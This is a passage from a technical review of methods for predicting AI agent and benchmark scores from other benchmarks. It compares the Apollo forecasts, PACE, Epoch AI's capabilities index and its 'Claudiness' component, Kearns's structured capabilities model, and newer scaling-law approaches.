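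The conversion from chat rating to agent score is likely to shift, because nearly all the models behind the Apollo curves dated from a period when most gains came from pretraining. Only one high-elicitation scaffold used a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. The researchers listed this as a limitation and expected reinforcement learning on agent tasks to make their forecasts too low. Four of the five were too low. Such training can teach a model to recover from failed commands or test its own patch without making its chat answers much more attractive to voters, so agent scores rise at a given rating. A formula built on capability components would shift in the same way if its input benchmarks did not respond to the new training.

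The evidence is thin because it consists of five forecasts on three benchmarks at one date. Four of the five measured scores come from Claude Opus 4.5, so a different leading model in January 2026 would have changed all four.

### Newer attempts to predict agent scores

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) also predicts agent performance from ordinary benchmarks, but it uses results on individual questions, whereas Ruan and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores. It selects about 100 of the roughly 60,000 questions in 19 benchmarks and uses them to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal, SWT-Bench (writing software tests) and GAIA (tasks for a general assistant).

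The researchers choose questions based on how closely the ranking of models on a question matches their ranking on the agent benchmark, and how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of scores. They find these patterns with a technique closely related to principal component analysis. A linear regression then predicts a model's agent score from its answers to the chosen questions. To keep the regression from fitting noise, the researchers repeatedly resample the agent tasks and fit it to the average scores from all the resamples.

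PACE was tested by leaving out each of 14 models in turn and predicting its score from the other 13. The average absolute error was under 4 points, and the predictions put about 85% of model pairs in the right order. PACE is also cheap. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, or $1.19 per problem, while most of the ordinary questions PACE uses cost less than one cent each.

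An error of 4 points is far smaller than the errors of the Apollo forecasts, but PACE's task was much easier. PACE measures each new model directly instead of forecasting its general ability, and the left-out model came from the same collection as the other 13. With 60,000 candidate questions and 13 models, many questions will match the agent ranking by chance. The researchers guard against this by choosing questions without looking at the left-out model, but they also tuned the regression's settings by held-out evaluation, which may make the error look slightly smaller than it is. An error of 4 points is also large at the top of a leaderboard. The ten best models on Bash Only were less than 7 points apart, so PACE could place a model among them but could not reliably rank it against the others.

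PACE does not include a test on later models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does, although its clearest failure concerns mathematics, not agents. The paper tests whether transcripts of models' answers can still distinguish the models when benchmark scores no longer do because most are near the maximum. In its main method, a judge compares the transcripts of two models to decide which is more capable. The study then predicts the abilities of models released half a year later.

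The predictions were mostly accurate, except for the first reasoning models. Judges from before the reasoning era underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025. The Apollo forecasts also underestimated models from later that year. With every method except the paired comparison, errors also grew the further a new model was above the strongest reference model, and forecasts of the frontier always involve models above that level.

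Epoch AI has built a possible replacement for the Elo step. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, released in October 2025, combines each model's scores on at least four of more than three dozen benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports that it predicts benchmark performance well. Because the index can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate, it might keep up with reasoning models better than a fixed set of inputs from 2024. Predicting scores on existing benchmarks is still easier than what the Apollo researchers tried to do, which was to forecast the best agent score for the following January eleven months ahead.

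## Whether the capability components stayed the same for newer models

Ruan and colleagues assumed that their capability components, a few fixed weighted sums of benchmark scores, describe every model, regardless of who trained it or when. They also assumed that each component rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute within a model family. Every observational forecast depends on the first assumption, but the second is needed only to estimate a model's components before training it.

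### One component rises with compute and two stay level

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, three components explain about 95% of the variance in newer open models' scores, close to the 96.7% in the 2024 collection. But the analysis covers six leaderboard tests rather than the eight original inputs, and three components out of six would explain at least half the variance even if the tests had nothing in common. Three components are still enough to summarize the scores, but they may differ from the 2024 components because Zhang and colleagues calculated new weights from the newer scores instead of using the 2024 weights.

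They then fitted a capability boundary to each component, as they had for each benchmark. Only the first component's boundary clearly rises with compute, while the other two are almost flat. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues had reported that the lower components also tend to rise within model families, though not in some, such as Falcon.

These findings can both be true. A boundary pools all families, so a trend within each family can disappear if the families start from different levels. For example, a small model trained mainly on code can score as high on a component that favours code as a much larger general model. Zhang and colleagues also fitted only the upper edge of the scores, although the sign of a component is arbitrary and reversing it would swap the upper and lower edges. Their curve can't slope downwards, so a boundary that fell with compute would look flat.

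The flat boundaries make forecasts for finished models only slightly less accurate, but they make it harder to estimate a future model's lower two components from its compute.

A bigger problem for the 2024 formulas appears in the same paper's analysis of the first version of the leaderboard, which supplied most of the original input scores. The best scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA rose a lot early on, but by the third of four periods the best scores on all six tests had stopped improving over time. By then, more compute still raised the best scores on MMLU but brought little or no gain on the other five tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tests were too old or their questions had leaked into training data.

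All six of those tests are inputs to the 2024 components. Under the published weights, a model that scores 95% on all eight inputs can add at most 0.13 to its first component, even with perfect scores. A Llama 2 model would gain as much from 1.8 times the compute. Two frontier models of quite different ability could therefore get nearly the same forecast.

### Whether the first component is just model size

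Kearns (2025) argues in his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that the first component is largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so extracting the greatest shared variation in scores will recover size even when size isn't an input. When he tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 BBH subtasks, the first component explained at least 73% of the variance in every run. In a typical run, an S-curve in the number of parameters accounted for about half of that component's variation (R² = 0.53).

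His other objection is that principal component analysis treats all variation in scores as ability. If an unusual answer format makes some models lose points on one test, that loss becomes part of their measured capability. He expected components built this way to overfit the tests they came from and to predict new tests less well.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly and gives each test its own error:

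capability = w log n + ε

transformed score = weighted sum of capabilities + error for that test

Here n is the model's number of parameters, w measures how much a capability grows with size, and ε is the part of the capability that size does not explain. The transformation subtracts the score expected from guessing and then applies the inverse of an S-curve. Kearns fitted five capabilities and compared them with an observational scaling law that used five principal components.

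He held out each subtask in turn and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted a formula for the held-out subtask on the lowest-scoring 80% of models and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%. The table gives the average squared error over the 19 subtasks. The last column, calculated from his published errors, leaves out Temporal sequences, a subtask about working out when someone could have done something.

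| Predictor | All 19 subtasks | Without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 | 0.894 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 | 0.995 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 | 2.354 |

These errors are on the transformed scale, so they are not comparable with the errors Ruan and colleagues reported. The transformation also stretches differences near 100%. Without the guessing correction, the gap between 95% and 99% counts as much as the gap between 50% and 84%.

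Both methods predicted clearly better than model size did, which supports the basic idea of predicting one test from others. The difference between the two methods is much less certain. The structured model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but a method with no real advantage would win at least that many about 18% of the time. Kearns reports that the difference in average error is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), but his test treated the errors as unrelated samples. Pairing them by subtask fits the design better and gives p ≈ 0.18, which is still not significant. About 70% of the gap between the averages comes from the Temporal sequences subtask.

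Ruan and colleagues could reply that a forecast doesn't need to separate size from ability. Their formula adds up all the components with fitted weights, so splitting the first component into two that carry the same information would not change any prediction. Kearns similarly concedes that his result is only a tentative criticism of using the method to extrapolate within model families.

His own figures also suggest that the first component reflects more than model size. When he removed the effect of parameter count from each subtask's scores, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the leading component shrank by only a fifth. Parameter count measures scale imperfectly, because developers train models of the same size on very different amounts of text, but much of the shared ability evidently remains once its effect is removed.

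Adding size to the model also may not be what split the dominant factor. In an ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, which included size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But a model with transformed scores and no information about size gave almost the same result, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split seems to come mostly from transforming the scores.

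Unlike the observational law, the structured model allows for errors in each test, estimates capabilities from transformed scores, and uses each model's parameter count. Kearns didn't test these changes separately, so any of them could explain the structured model's small advantage in prediction error. The inputs were also much narrower than the eight benchmarks in the 2024 formulas, since all 19 subtasks are multiple-choice questions from one collection.

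The thesis is more useful as evidence about when abilities appear. Its three main factors start to rise at different model sizes. The first to rise covers counting and simple parsing, the second covers sarcasm and common-sense judgement, and the third covers keeping track of several steps. The third factor shows up mostly in the largest models and includes the temporal sequences subtask. All three methods had their largest error on this subtask, as expected, since the weaker models in the fit barely have the ability. Better statistics reduced that error from 10.1 to 5.9, which is still five times the structured model's average.

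### Frontier models and the "Claudiness" component

Frontier models are a harder test because their developers compete on different capabilities. In its Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's capabilities. It fits an S-curve for each benchmark to convert that number into an expected score, so the index works like an observational scaling law with a single component. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

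The assumption holds fairly well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that ranks high on one kind of test usually ranks high on the others, though there are many exceptions.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after the Gemini 3 release of November 2025, examines how benchmark scores vary beyond what a single capability number captures. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimates missing scores from the five most similar models. The first component has positive weights of similar size on all its main benchmarks and captures about half the variance. The second is only slightly larger than random data would produce, and the rest are no larger than noise.

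The second component gives high values to models that are good at agentic tasks for their overall level but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Its largest positive weights are on The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSUniverse and OSWorld (operating a computer) and an environment based on the factory-building game Factorio. Its largest negative weights are on VideoMME (questions about videos), VPCT (physical reasoning from images) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values are all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI.

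This doesn't look like any component from 2024. Ruan and colleagues' second component contrasted mathematics and code with common sense. The two analyses can't be matched directly, because all eight of the original inputs date from before 2023 and Epoch AI's newer analysis excludes them. The drop in the first component's share, from about 80% to about half, is also hard to interpret, because Epoch AI used more varied tests and a narrower range of models. Both would lower the share even if nothing about the models had changed.

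The second component is only borderline significant, but it matches what Anthropic is known to prioritise, and a later result is consistent with it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares separate versions of the index for each subject. GPT-6 Astra has a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by six points, almost a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the overall scale.

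Forecast errors are therefore likely to cluster by developer. A formula based on general ability alone would tend to predict agent scores that are too low for Claude models and too high for OpenAI's. This bias may have contributed to the errors in the Apollo forecasts, since four of the five measured scores came from Claude Opus 4.5. A second component could correct the bias, but only as long as the companies keep the same priorities.

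The essay gives two possible reasons why a single component explains so much. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world.

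If the link between skills is deep, the relation between an old test and a new one should last. If the link is contingent, the relation lasts only while developers keep improving both kinds of skill at about the same rate, so a formula fitted in one year could fail when companies shift their spending. The best MATH scores rose steadily while the boundaries for most other benchmarks barely moved, which fits the contingent view a little better.

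### Equal on the index but 17 points apart at work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work rather than on a benchmark, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the index.

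A formula that used only the index would have predicted nearly the same result for both models, so it would have been off by 8 or 9 points for at least one of them. That error is larger than the typical errors on the 2024 language tasks, even though the index covers far more benchmarks than the original eight.

An earlier round had a different result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Those two models were also close on the index, at 164 and 166. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, the new Claude improved by about 17 points within a few weeks while OpenAI's new model did not improve, a difference the index did not show.

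The gap is in the direction the Claudiness component would predict, since these tasks require models to gather context and use tools. But it is one comparison between two models, on tasks from a single organisation whose staff also did the grading. It is better evidence that models with equal index values can differ greatly than of how often they do.

### Reasoning models and the old components

The capability components from the 2024 fit are least likely to describe reasoning models well. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to think at length before answering, which no base model in that fit had learned to do.

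A simple, direct test would use the 2024 weights to calculate a reasoning model's three components, then reconstruct its eight input scores from them. If the reconstructed scores were much further from the real ones than they were for the original models, three fixed components would no longer be enough. Even if the reconstruction worked, researchers would still need to check whether the formula predicted the target score, because a reasoning model could have the same components as an older model but do much better on difficult mathematics. No one appears to have published either check.

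The large analyses of open models can't replace these tests. Most of their data come from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Kearns, its creators closed it because their six benchmarks did not assess models' improving reasoning and agentic abilities. Its software scored BBH by checking which answer letter the model assigned the highest probability, so models couldn't reason before answering. Reasoning models were also a small share of the thousands on the leaderboard, and a few unusual models hardly change the proportion of variance that three components explain.

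The leading reasoning models in Epoch AI's component analysis don't form a separate group. At the low end of the second component, the reasoning models GPT-5 and o4-mini appear beside versions of GPT-4o, which does not reason at length. At the Claude end, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears next to Claude Opus 4, which can think for longer when asked. A model's score on this component seems to depend more on its developer than on whether it is a reasoning model. However, Epoch AI combined each model's reasoning settings and kept its highest scores, which rules out the easiest comparison, between the same model with and without extended thinking.

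The best evidence for a change is still indirect. The underestimates of early reasoning models' mathematical ability in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* suggest that the relation between older measures and mathematics shifted, but they don't show how large a 2024 formula's errors would be.

### Methods that do without components

Two newer methods avoid the problem by not using capability components. Neither serves the same purpose as an observational scaling law, but both are somewhat relevant to whether the original assumptions were sound.

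van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with benchmarks on which small models score close to zero and therefore show no trend. They make each question easier by revealing part of a worked solution, or by letting a stronger model influence the answer. They then fit one formula to accuracy at every model size and level of help, and use it to predict the accuracy of larger models with no help. Across several model families and three benchmarks (GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions), the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law.

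The formula assumes that extra help and extra scale can substitute for each other at a constant rate. This worked fairly well even for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, whose models can reason at length. Progress within one of these families can therefore still be close to one-dimensional on a given benchmark, much as the first component was within families in 2024. However, the method does not examine the lower components or compare families, and a comparison between families is needed to test whether the components stayed fixed.

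Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replace the fixed formula with a small neural network. It predicts how a model's accuracy on a task will change over the rest of training from the accuracy so far, the amount of computation between measurements, and the probability the model gives to each of about 256,000 words of text. They trained it on 144 training runs of models with up to one billion parameters, covering 66 tasks.

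The researchers then gave the network the first 20% of new training runs and had it predict the other 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped formulas that convert a model's average loss into accuracy. Those formulas had the advantage of using the true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also nearly right, since 77.6% of the results fell inside intervals meant to contain 80%.

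The comparison doesn't show whether the network would outperform observational scaling laws, because it didn't include them. The two approaches also have different uses. The network needs checkpoints from early in a training run, so it helps a developer decide whether to continue the run, but it can't estimate how another company's finished model will do on a new benchmark. The tests included models with up to 12 billion parameters but no instruction-tuned or reasoning models.

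Even so, one of its findings applies to any formula fitted to past models. The error of the S-shaped formulas was about four times as large on model families with different training text and architectures as on new runs of familiar models. The network's advantage was greatest on these unfamiliar families, partly because it had each model's earlier results. On MMLU, a version given only the earlier accuracy scores was off by 2.1 points, against 2.0 for the full network and 3.6 for the S-shaped formula. A few measurements of the new model on the target task may therefore improve a forecast more than a better set of components from older models.
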